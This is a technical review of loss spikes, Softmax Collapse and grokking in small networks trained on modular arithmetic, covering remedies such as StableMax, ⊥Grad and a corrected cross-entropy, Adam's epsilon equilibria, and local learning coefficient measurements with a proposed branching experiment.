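Computing the loss in fp64 removes the late spikes without changing the optimizer, so held-out accuracy can be compared with and without them. But rounding causes these spikes by deleting part of the gradient, and without that part a network may stop learning whether or not it spikes. Some remedies restore the missing gradient, while others only suppress the spikes, and the two kinds affect held-out accuracy very differently.

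### Collapse stops progress on held-out data

Prieto and colleagues tracked held-out accuracy alongside Softmax Collapse, the rounding of the correct-class gradient to zero. They trained their main network, which had two hidden layers of width 200, on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs, about 5,100, as training data, held-out accuracy stayed at chance. With more training data, accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in fp64 delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while a 16-bit format made the collapse happen earlier and lowered accuracy.

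To check that the missing gradient was the cause, they took a network that was already generalizing and, at epoch 6,000, removed the correct-class signal by multiplying the correct logit by zero. Held-out accuracy stopped improving from that point. The multiplication also changes the probabilities of the wrong classes, so it is a cruder intervention than collapse itself.

They also tried the reverse, preventing collapse where it normally happens. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

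$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0. \end{cases}$$

With two classes and logits of $x$ and $-x$, the wrong class's term in the sum is $1/(1+x)^2$ times the correct class's. In fp32, rounding removes the smaller term only when this ratio falls below $2^{-24}$, which requires logits of about 4,095 and −4,095. Under ordinary softmax, the same happens at about 8.3 and −8.3.

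With StableMax, the network grokked when trained on the same 40% of the pairs, still without weight decay. It also grokked on two other standard tasks. Its weight norm rose substantially during grokking, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink, as they did in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers.

A second method, ⊥Grad, stops the optimizer from simply scaling up the weights. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by $2^L$ and leaves the predictions alone. ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

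$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta.$$

Under gradient descent the squared norm then grows only by $\eta^2\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2$ per step. A transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 iterations. In a comparison on modular addition, training and held-out accuracy reached 100% almost together with ⊥Grad, leaving almost no delay of the kind that defines grokking. ⊥Grad was also faster than the best weight decay setting they found in that comparison. More weight decay shortened the delay up to a point, but at a strength of 8 the network no longer generalized fully.

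Prieto and colleagues designed both methods to test their theory, and StableMax reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks. It lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 69.3% to 65.9%. It also lowered how often a small language model's top five guesses included the correct next token, from 60.5% to 51.9%. ⊥Grad came within a percentage point of the baseline on both tasks.

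These experiments measured collapse, not spikes, but they suggest how spikes might affect learning. Prieto and colleagues' unregularized networks stopped learning after collapse, while Thilak and colleagues' division run, also without weight decay, went through slingshots and eventually generalized. Prieto and colleagues guessed that a slingshot moves the network out of full collapse, letting it learn again. If so, a spike helps only because the computed gradient is wrong, and a network with the correct gradient could keep learning without one.

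They also found that a large epsilon in Adam sometimes stopped grokking before any collapse, in cases where a smaller value let learning continue. This supports the simpler reading of the 2022 epsilon sweep, that the network with an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ failed to generalize because its late steps had become too small.

### Accuracy steps in modular division

The best evidence that spikes help is still their timing within single runs. In Liu and colleagues' division run, for example, held-out accuracy stepped up at each spike. They think each spike pushes the network out of its current low-loss state and into a different region, where it may find a flatter solution. This resembles the parity experiments, in which random jumps helped about as much as slingshots did.

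Liu and colleagues could remove the spikes by computing the loss in fp64, but they report no held-out accuracy for a spike-free version of this run. It is therefore unclear whether the spikes sped up generalization or a network with the correct gradient would have reached 100% much earlier.

### A corrected cross-entropy

In October 2026, Jonathan Barron, Dan Gnanapragasam and Michael Tschannen of Google DeepMind ran similar comparisons on other tasks. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, they rewrote the loss so it keeps the small gradient without a higher-precision format.

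As before, let $S$ be the sum of $e^{-(z_y-z_k)}$ over the wrong classes. The probability of the correct class is $1/(1+S)$, and its gradient is that probability minus 1. Putting both terms over the same denominator gives

$$g_y = \frac{1}{1+S} - 1 = -\frac{S}{1+S}.$$

The two forms are equal in exact arithmetic. In fp32, once $S$ is below $6\times10^{-8}$, the first form gives $1-1=0$. The second still has $S$ in the numerator, so it gives $-S$ even when the denominator rounds to 1. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the result is $-3.05\times10^{-8}$, as it should be. The wrong-class gradients are

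$$g_k = \frac{e^{-(z_y-z_k)}}{1+S},$$

and they add up to $S/(1+S)$, so the total over all classes is zero again. The corrected gradient survives until $S$ itself is too small to represent, at a margin of about 88, or 103 on hardware that keeps the very smallest numbers.

The loss needs the same treatment, since $\log(1+S)$ also rounds to zero. Numerical libraries provide log1p, which computes it accurately without first adding 1 to $S$. The code then works only with differences between the correct logit and the others, so automatic differentiation makes the correct-class gradient equal to minus the sum of the other classes' gradients.

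The first published code contained a mistake. It computed $\log S$ as an intermediate step, which fails when $S$ is exactly zero and makes the gradients NaN (undefined). Maaz found this by generating random logits and checking that the gradients of each output probability added up to zero. The failure would also occur in a language model's attention layers, where the first token can attend only to itself and every other entry is minus infinity. Maaz fixed it by applying log1p to $S$ directly. In an erratum, Barron and colleagues say that an AI agent apparently introduced the mistake while simplifying the code for the paper, and that the internal code they used for their results didn't contain it.

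### Removing the spikes in networks with weight decay

For their main comparison, Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalization to add modulo 31, using half of the 961 pairs. They ran AdamW for 10,000 full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.001, a beta2 of 0.98 and a weight decay of 1. They varied only the loss function, the number format of the logits and Adam's epsilon. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, with the spread over three to five random seeds. Margins here are $-\ln S$.

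| Loss | Accuracy at epsilon $10^{-8}$ | At $10^{-12}$ | At $10^{-16}$ | Final margins, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, fp32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 | 13.0, 15.1, 12.7 |
| Corrected, bf16 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 2.4 | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 | 5.1, 5.6, 5.8 |
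| Standard, fp64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 | 17.9, 27.4, 30.1 |
| Zero-sum gradients, fp32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 | 17.0, 18.9, 18.9 |
| StableMax, fp32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 | 3,200, 5,661, 6,313 |

At the default epsilon in fp32, the standard loss produced repeated spikes and ended at 94.3% held-out accuracy, while the corrected loss produced none and ended at 100%. The gap is about 27 of the 480 held-out pairs, hardly larger than the spread between seeds. Part of the gap may also depend on where in a spike cycle training stopped, since accuracy dropped and recovered with the spikes. The speed of learning is firmer evidence, because the network grokked sooner with the corrected loss on all five seeds.

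The cycle in these runs resembles the hinge-loss slingshots, because weight decay can pull collapsed examples back below the threshold. The spikes have no visible benefit here, presumably because weight decay already keeps the weights from growing too large.

The result was the same on three other tasks, addition modulo 113 and two polynomials modulo 97, each trained with weight decay and an epsilon of $10^{-12}$. In fp32, the standard loss spiked when the margin reached the threshold. Training with the corrected loss in fp32 matched training with the standard loss in fp64 and reached 100% accuracy.

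The row for zero-sum gradients separates the effect of the spikes from that of the missing gradient. This remedy, in which Liu and colleagues subtract the average logit gradient, eliminated the spikes. But at an epsilon of $10^{-12}$, held-out accuracy ended at 48.9%, compared with 96.4% for the standard loss, which had spikes. A network without spikes can therefore generalize much worse than one with them.

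The remedy fails because it restores only $1/K$ of the correct class's gradient on a collapsed example, and it gives the same value to a wrong class with almost no probability. The update still lowers the logits of the most likely wrong classes, but it raises the other two equally, so it no longer separates the correct answer from a very unlikely wrong one. This matters little at the default epsilon, because the margin stops growing just past the threshold.

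At $10^{-12}$, accuracy was lowest with a damaged gradient and no spikes, higher with a damaged gradient and spikes, and highest with the correct gradient and no spikes. We would expect this order if Prieto and colleagues are right that spikes partly make up for collapse. The comparison is imperfect because subtracting the average also changes the gradients in other ways. The bf16 runs also complicate this explanation, because with the standard loss the margin stalled near the bf16 threshold of 5.5, yet accuracy still exceeded 93%. Weight decay may be able to bring collapsed examples back without a large spike when the threshold is so low.

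(StableMax's enormous margins are less alarming than they look. With two classes, logits of 1,600 and −1,600 make the correct answer about 2.6 million times as likely as the wrong one, which under ordinary softmax takes a margin of only 14.8.)

### The margin where Adam and weight decay balance

With the corrected loss, the final margin depended on Adam's epsilon and hardly at all on the number format. When AdamW's step balances weight decay, the gradient on a weight $\theta$ has size

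$$|g| = \epsilon\,\frac{\lambda|\theta|}{1-\lambda|\theta|},$$

whatever the learning rate and the betas. At large margins the gradient is proportional to $S$, say $|g| = AS$, so taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln S = \ln\frac1\epsilon + \ln\frac{A\,(1-\lambda|\theta|)}{\lambda|\theta|}.$$

The last term doesn't depend directly on epsilon, and Barron and colleagues leave it out. Their estimate of the equilibrium margin is therefore $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, or 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8 for the three settings in the table. The measured values of 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 are within 0.5 of these estimates.

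In a format with $b$ significant bits, the equilibrium lies below the collapse threshold only if Adam's epsilon is larger than $2^{-b}$:

| Format | Collapse threshold | Smallest epsilon that keeps the equilibrium below it |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 5.5 | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ |
| fp32 | 16.6 | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |
| fp64 | 36.7 | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ |

The default epsilon of $10^{-8}$ is therefore too small for fp32. Barron and colleagues report that at $10^{-7}$ the standard loss settles without spiking. The safety gap at that value is only half a unit, about the size of the error in the estimate, so other networks may need a slightly larger epsilon.

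Barron and colleagues tested the formula with LaProp, a variant of Adam that normalizes each gradient before averaging it. With weight decay, the margin levelled off near $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for every nonzero $\epsilon$ tested. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the margin kept growing to about 81, where the gradients became too small to represent.

Without weight decay, the margin in their runs passed $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ and kept rising. This may explain why the networks of Thilak and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, which had no weight decay, needed an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ to stop spiking. Once gradients are far below epsilon, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$, and the margin $\gamma$ follows roughly

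$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = C\,\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,e^{-\gamma},$$

where $C$ depends on the network and the data. It follows that $e^{\gamma}$ grows by about $C\eta/\epsilon$ per step, so the time needed to reach any fixed threshold is proportional to epsilon. Going from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ makes that wait about ten times as long. A large epsilon therefore postpones collapse in these networks, perhaps beyond the end of the run, without ruling it out.

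### A spike without weight decay

Thilak and colleagues' original claim was about networks with no explicit regularization. Barron and colleagues tested this case on a two-layer network that had no weight decay or layer normalization and learned to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. They used fp32, five random seeds and an epsilon of $10^{-16}$.

With either loss, held-out accuracy rose to 61% by about step 1,250. The margin then reached 16.6. Under the standard loss, a single spike cut accuracy to 23%, while the network with the corrected loss continued to improve, reaching 85%. On $a^3+b$ modulo 97, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

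Up to the threshold, the standard and corrected losses give nearly the same gradients, which makes this a much better matched comparison than the epsilon sweep. It also shows a network without regularization continuing to generalize without slingshots. But it can't overturn the modular division result by itself. The very small epsilon allows much larger multipliers late in training than the default does. The network had also generalized a good deal before its first spike, so a spike could undo that progress, whereas held-out accuracy in the 2022 division run had barely moved for 100,000 steps. We also can't infer from one destructive early spike what dozens of spikes would do over 500,000 steps.

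Rounding can reduce accuracy even when there is nothing left to learn. Barron and colleagues gave a student network the exact weights of a teacher that had mastered addition modulo 53, then trained it to match the teacher's outputs. The correct gradient is zero, so the student should not change. But standard code computes the two networks' probabilities in slightly different ways, so rounding leaves a small difference between them. In bf16 this difference was about $10^{-3}$, and Adam amplified it until the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. In fp32 it was about $10^{-8}$, and the student's outputs briefly moved away from the teacher's, then settled close to them. Computing the difference directly from the logits kept the student at 100% accuracy in every format.

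### Spikes as an accidental cut in the learning rate

Barron and colleagues found that spikes did harm in their runs, though spikes accompanied better accuracy in others. They proposed that the difference depends on what controls the weight norm, in particular layer normalization before the output layer.

If the weights below a layer normalization double, the features double too, and the normalization undoes this, so the logits stay the same. Only the direction of those weights matters. With $n$ weights, an Adam step of nearly full size has a length of about $\eta\sqrt n$, and it turns the weight vector through an angle of roughly

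$$\frac{\eta\sqrt n}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Doubling the norm of weights that feed into layer normalization halves the angle by which an update of the same size turns them. If a spike inflates these weights and nothing shrinks them afterwards, every later step changes the network less, as if the learning rate had been cut. Lowering the learning rate late in training often helps a network settle, so this alone might improve accuracy after a spike. Weight decay would make such a cut unnecessary, and without layer normalization the larger weights would change the logits directly.

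The reasoning is sound, but Barron and colleagues don't support it with a run that has layer normalization and no weight decay. Existing measurements don't provide that evidence either. Thilak and colleagues tracked the norm of the last layer, which comes after the normalization, so its growth does change the logits. For the lower layers, they reported a cosine distance, which doesn't measure growth. The inflation would also have to build up over many steps, since a single Adam step moves the weights only a short distance.

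Liu and colleagues' division run is a more serious problem for the explanation. They state that they disabled layer normalization in their primary unregularized runs on this task, and they used no weight decay. If the run with the accuracy steps had these settings, spikes accompanied better generalization in a network where this mechanism could not operate. That isn't certain, because their list of settings gives 100,000 training steps while the accuracy curve extends to 500,000, so the longer run may have differed in other ways too.

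A matched experiment could settle whether the gains in accuracy come from the spikes themselves or from the drop in effective learning rate they cause. It would train the division transformer, with layer normalization and no weight decay, from the same seed with the standard loss and with the corrected one. A third run would use the corrected loss but, wherever the standard run spiked, lower the learning rate by the same factor that the weights below the normalization had grown. If Barron and colleagues are right, this third run should show the same steps in held-out accuracy without any spikes. The reverse test would keep the standard loss and scale those weights back to their earlier norm after each spike, adjusting Adam's two moments to match. This would leave the logits unchanged at that moment but undo the accidental cut in the effective learning rate, so the gains in accuracy should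 disappear.

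## Whether a spike marks a change in the learned solution

Held-out accuracy alone can't show whether a spike changed what a network had learned. Accuracy can drop during a spike and recover without any change in the solution, and two networks that both score 100% may compute their answers differently. Singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient (LLC), gives a more exact way to compare solutions. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

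### How the posterior chooses between solutions

Bayesian statistics gives every setting of the weights a probability, called the posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-nL}$ times a prior. Here $L$ is the average training loss over $n$ examples, and the prior is how plausible those weights were before any data arrived. The free energy of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of its total posterior probability, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

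A region can have low free energy because its best point has a low loss, or because many weights near that point do almost as well. The LLC, written $\lambda$, measures how scarce those nearby weights are. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\delta^\lambda$ as $\delta$ approaches 0. For a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has an LLC of 1. The loss $w_1^2$ has an LLC of only 1/2, because changing $w_2$ doesn't affect it.

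Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, write the free energy of a region $\alpha$ as approximately

$$F_n(\alpha) \approx nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha \ln n + c_\alpha,$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the loss at its best point and $c_\alpha$ hardly depends on $n$. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the LLC term only as its logarithm. With few examples, the posterior tends to favour a simple solution even if its loss is higher, and with many it favours a lower loss even if the solution is more complex. A Bayesian phase transition is the point at which two regions swap places in this ranking.

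Their toy model compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but an LLC of 8.5 and a constant term that is 2.75 higher. The two free energies are equal when

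$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\ln n + 2.75 = 0,$$

which gives about 601 examples. When Chen, Lau and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, its weight shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

Grokking is a different sort of case, because a memorizing solution and a generalizing one can fit the training data equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that their LLCs are 60 and 20, that their constant terms are equal, and that there are 4,000 training examples. Their free energies then differ by

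$$(60-20)\ln 4000 \approx 332.$$

The posterior favours the simpler solution by $e^{332}$, or about $10^{144}$ to 1. The memorizing solution could offset this only if its average loss per example were 0.083 lower, which is impossible once both losses are close to zero. More data would probably widen the gap. In informal experiments on small networks, the LLC grew roughly with the number of table entries when the network had memorized a random table, but only in proportion to the modulus when it had learned modular addition.

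In this example the ranking is the same for every $n$ above 1, so there is no phase transition in the Bayesian sense. Chen, Lau and colleagues similarly point out that a region with a lower loss, LLC and constant term than another ranks above it at every sample size. While a network groks, its training set stays the same but its weights move, and the posterior doesn't determine when they move.

### Preference and movement

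Chen, Lau and colleagues trained the toy model on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent. At that sample size, the hexagon's free energy is 7.4 lower than the pentagon's by the formula, which favors the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1, but they never saw training go from a pentagon to a hexagon. When two regions are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, a move between them may be too unlikely at each step to appear in a run of ordinary length.

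They define a dynamical transition as a move during training in which the weights go from near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) to near another without stopping at a third. They found no necessary relation between dynamical and Bayesian transitions, but they conjecture that the dynamical transitions seen in practice usually have an underlying Bayesian transition. In their runs, every dynamical transition lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC. A move from memorizing to generalizing at equal loss would lower the LLC, so it has no such Bayesian counterpart unless the constant terms happen to produce one.

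Beta2 and Adam's epsilon appear nowhere in the free energy. Rounding changes it only slightly. On a confidently classified example, fp32 gets the loss wrong by at most about $6\times10^{-8}$, which over 4,000 examples comes to 0.00024, compared with a difference of 332. The same rounding can delete the entire correct-class gradient. These settings can therefore decide when training moves, and even whether it ever reaches the preferred solution, but they don't alter which solution the posterior prefers. (Weight decay is different. It acts roughly like a prior, so it affects the constant term.)

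Finding a numerical cause for the spikes therefore doesn't answer the question about learning.

### What can happen to the solution at a spike

There are three possibilities:

- **Return.** The network goes back to the solution it had before.
- **Displacement.** The spike carries the network to a different solution, one it would not have reached at that point without the spike.
- **Coincidence.** The network was already changing, and the spike happened during the change or merely made it visible.

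After a spike on a quadratic loss, Adam can only return to the same minimum, because there is only one. On a parabola, that minimum has a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 1/2 before, during and after the spike.

A large change in a network's weights doesn't establish that its learned solution has changed. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes many weights but leaves the network's function the same. Thilak and colleagues found that the weights of the lower layers had turned farther from their initial direction in runs with slingshots. This makes a return to the same weights unlikely, but it doesn't show that the network computed anything new.

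Changes in the features also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues found that after a spike, the mean feature and the logits quickly fell back to their size before the inflation, while the weight norms stayed about the same. They suspect that the large update breaks an alignment between the lower layers' weights and patterns in the inputs, so the same inputs produce smaller features. If so, part of the rapid feature change at a slingshot only undoes the growth that led up to it.

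In an appendix to their paper on the lagging second moment, Bai and colleagues studied how spikes affect generalization. They trained a transformer to find marker items, called anchors, in sequences, using 1,800 sequences for training and 200 for testing. They sorted the spikes into four types. The last column of the table lists the explanations consistent with each type.

| Type | Before the spike | After the spike | Possible explanations |
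|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses falling | Both resume their fall | Return, or displacement to an equally good solution |
| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls rapidly | Displacement to a better solution, or coincidence |
| Malignant | Both losses low | Training loss keeps falling, test loss levels off | Displacement to a worse solution, or overfitting that had already begun |
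| Catastrophic | Both losses low | Neither recovers | The network loses its solution and finds no other |

In all four cases the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, exceeded the same stability limit. Crossing the limit therefore predicts that the loss will spike, but not what the network will be like afterwards. Bai and colleagues do not explain why some spikes are benign and others malignant.

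The paper suggests that spikes may mark moves between different basins of the loss, but it classifies them by their loss curves alone. A test loss averaged over 200 sequences can also be misleading, since a single wrong answer with a margin of 20 adds 0.1 to the average. More importantly, the experiments included no runs continued without the spike, so a benign spike could have occurred when the test loss was about to fall anyway.

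The modular-arithmetic runs include likely examples of each possibility. Notsawo and colleagues saw slingshots continue after their networks had generalized and accuracy was already high, so these look like returns to the same solution. In Nanda and colleagues' two-layer network, the circuit grew fairly smoothly through a run with slingshots, which favours coincidence. In the clearest case of displacement, on $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, a spike undid much of the network's progress on held-out data.

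When accuracy on modular division jumps near a loss spike, the spike may have moved the network to a different solution, or the two events may only coincide. The spike might also wipe out memorized answers that had been masking a generalizing circuit, which would change the solution without creating the part that generalizes. Telling these possibilities apart requires looking inside the network before the spike as well as after it.

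### The LLC during grokking

If grokking moves a network to a simpler solution, its local learning coefficient (LLC) should fall as held-out accuracy rises. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this on addition modulo 53 in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units that square their input, using a squared-error loss and very light weight decay. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed constant and held-out accuracy rose sharply. The LLC curve closely followed the held-out loss, even though they estimated the LLC from training data alone.

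They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and measures total curvature. The trace rose and fell with the LLC until grokking ended. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise, although accuracy no longer changed. A network can therefore become simpler, as measured by the LLC, while the loss around it becomes more sharply curved. For this reason, the curvature peaks that Thilak and colleagues measured at slingshots can't replace LLC measurements.

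In the same paper, the evidence for a drop in the LLC comes from the measured curve rather than the theory. For a generalizing solution with modulus $p$ and $K$ hidden units, the theory gives a generic LLC of $K(3p-1)/2$, which is about 80,900 in this network. For a memorizing solution it gives at most $pK/2$, or about 27,100. Taken at face value, the formulas imply that the LLC should rise during grokking, but they aren't directly comparable because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and leaves out its weights. Cullen and colleagues also stress that a trained network may use fewer distinct hidden units than it has, which would lower the generalizing value. That value would fall below the memorizing maximum only if the network used no more than about a third of its hidden units as distinct units.

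In earlier informal experiments on modular addition, the LLC tracked held-out loss. When others repeated the experiments, however, the weight norm followed much the same curve as the LLC. In such a run, the LLC may add little to the weight norm, which takes far less compute to measure. Slingshots would be a better test of the LLC's value because the last layer's norm grows during them, so a falling LLC could not simply reflect shrinking weights.

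A drop in free energy is also a weak predictor of timing. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. By analogy with chemical reactions, whose speed depends exponentially on an energy, he tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. The relationship went in the expected direction but was weak. The same test on the polygon model was inconclusive, and the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. One reason may be that a chemical reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier, not on the energy difference between start and finish. Lakkapragada lists a way of estimating such barriers as future work.

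None of these measurements tracks the LLC through slingshot cycles. The closest are the two parity runs from 2024, one with optimizer resets and one without. No published study appears to have done the same for modular division, the task on which most claims about slingshots and grokking are based.

### Why an estimate in mid-spike is hard to read

The obvious measurement would be to estimate the LLC at every step through a spike, but the estimates from the spike itself would mean very little. The standard estimator starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and lets them wander. A sampler takes small gradient steps with added noise, and a restoring force keeps it near the start. The estimate is

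$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\bar L - L(w^*)\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss along the way. With 4,000 examples the factor in front is 482, so an LLC of 20 means that wandering raises the loss by 0.041 on average, and an LLC of 60 means that it raises it by 0.124. (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) prints this factor upside down in its general formula.)

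The estimator assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, which isn't true in the middle of a spike. Suppose the loss has jumped to 4.6, as in a modular-division spike, and the sampler soon moves to weights with an average loss of 0.1. The estimate is then $482\times(0.1-4.6)$, or about $-2{,}170$, even though a true LLC can't be negative. This estimate mainly reflects how far the loss could fall, and it would be large and negative whatever solution the network was heading for.

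*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) warns that estimates can be negative even at a true minimum if the sampler moves to an area of lower loss. Smaller steps or shorter runs reduce the risk, but the sampler may then explore too little. A stronger restoring force also helps, but it obscures the shape of the loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues got negative values at their most degenerate polygons, though the estimates still ranked the polygons correctly. Some informal experiments confined the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, so it couldn't move directly downhill. This gives steadier estimates during training, but a point where the loss still slopes is not a solution.

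In the calm stretches between spikes, there is strictly speaking no LLC to estimate, because cross-entropy without weight decay has no minimum at any finite weights. In the earlier example of a single weight with loss $e^{-w}$, moving the weight by 1 in the harmful direction from $w=17$ raises the loss by only $7\times10^{-8}$. Multiplied by 482, this is still practically nothing, so the estimate comes out near zero, whereas an ordinary one-weight minimum has an LLC of 1/2. An estimate can therefore fall just because the margins have grown. Since the last layer grows before every slingshot, a falling estimate in that phase wouldn't show that the network had found a simpler solution.

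Careful sampling can remove some of the noise. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends plotting the running estimate for each sampling run to find runs that diverge, haven't settled or have escaped from the starting region. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared sampling algorithms on networks of linear layers, whose true LLC can be calculated, and found that those with Adam-style or RMSProp-style rescaling were the most accurate.

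### A branching experiment

A direct test would split a single run shortly before a spike, leaving one branch unchanged and changing one setting in the other to prevent the spike. If both branches later reach the same solution, the spike wasn't needed to reach it.

Modular division with Adam and no weight decay is the natural place to start, because the 2022 claim was about that case. Each checkpoint must include the weights, both of Adam's moments, the step count and the state of the random number generator that orders the batches. Restarting without the moments would reset the optimizer, and in the parity experiments a reset was enough to shrink the spikes.

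Computing the loss in fp64 is the cleanest change if the checkpoint comes from before examples begin to collapse. But it also restores the missing gradient, which might improve the solution even if spikes had no effect.

Lowering beta2 complements the fp64 run because it targets the spike and leaves the rounding error in place. For modular division, the boundary in *Beyond Quadratic Loss* suggests lowering beta2 from 0.98 to below about 0.73. This may introduce a different instability, because Adam's step size has no upper bound once beta2 is below 0.81, the square of beta1. If the fp64 and low-beta2 branches agree with each other and differ from the branch that spiked, the spike is the likely cause. If only the fp64 branch differs, the restored gradient is the better explanation.

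Each checkpoint needs several continuations of every kind, with different batch orders. Small differences between runs grow quickly once training is unstable, so two continuations may diverge by chance. The spread among continuations of the same kind shows how large a difference between kinds must be to suggest more than chance.

After the spike has passed and the branches are calm again, three comparisons matter:

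1. **Predictions.** The networks answer every entry in the division table, including the held-out ones. Their errors are more informative than their accuracy, because two networks with equal accuracy can fail on different entries.
2. **Circuits.** For addition, one can read off the frequencies the network uses and compute the restricted and excluded losses at the checkpoint and afterwards. Division needs a relabelling first. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting exponents modulo 96, and one can look for frequencies in the exponents.
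3. **LLC.** The sampler should use the same settings and an fp64 loss for every network. To keep larger margins from passing for simplicity, one can rescale each last layer so that all the networks have the same average margin. If that layer has no bias terms, this doesn't change any prediction.

The LLC can't replace the comparison of circuits. In the informal experiments on modular addition, networks with the same modulus learned four to seven circuits, yet their LLCs were within about 10% of one another. A network could therefore switch from one set of frequencies to another during a spike without visibly changing its LLC.

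The table gives the main outcomes. "Old" means the solution at the checkpoint, judged by all three comparisons.

| Branch with the spike | Branch without the spike | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Old solution | Old solution | The spike was a return |
| New solution | Same new solution at about the same time | The change was already under way |
| New solution | Same new solution, but much later | The spike sped up a change that doesn't require it |
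| New solution | Old solution, even after a far longer run | The spike carried the network to another solution |
| Old or damaged solution | Better solution | The spike, or the rounding error behind it, held the network back |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse if the run without spikes is too short, and the 2022 sweep over Adam's epsilon has this weakness. If the LLC fell but the predictions and circuits stayed the same, the result would fit neither row exactly. Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, so a spike might also simplify the weights without changing what they compute.

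Whether a spike marks a change in the learned solution may also depend on when it occurs. The first spike might move a network that has only memorized its training data to a different solution, while a later spike, after the network already generalizes, might change nothing. Repeating the test at several spikes in the same run would show whether one explanation applies to all of them.
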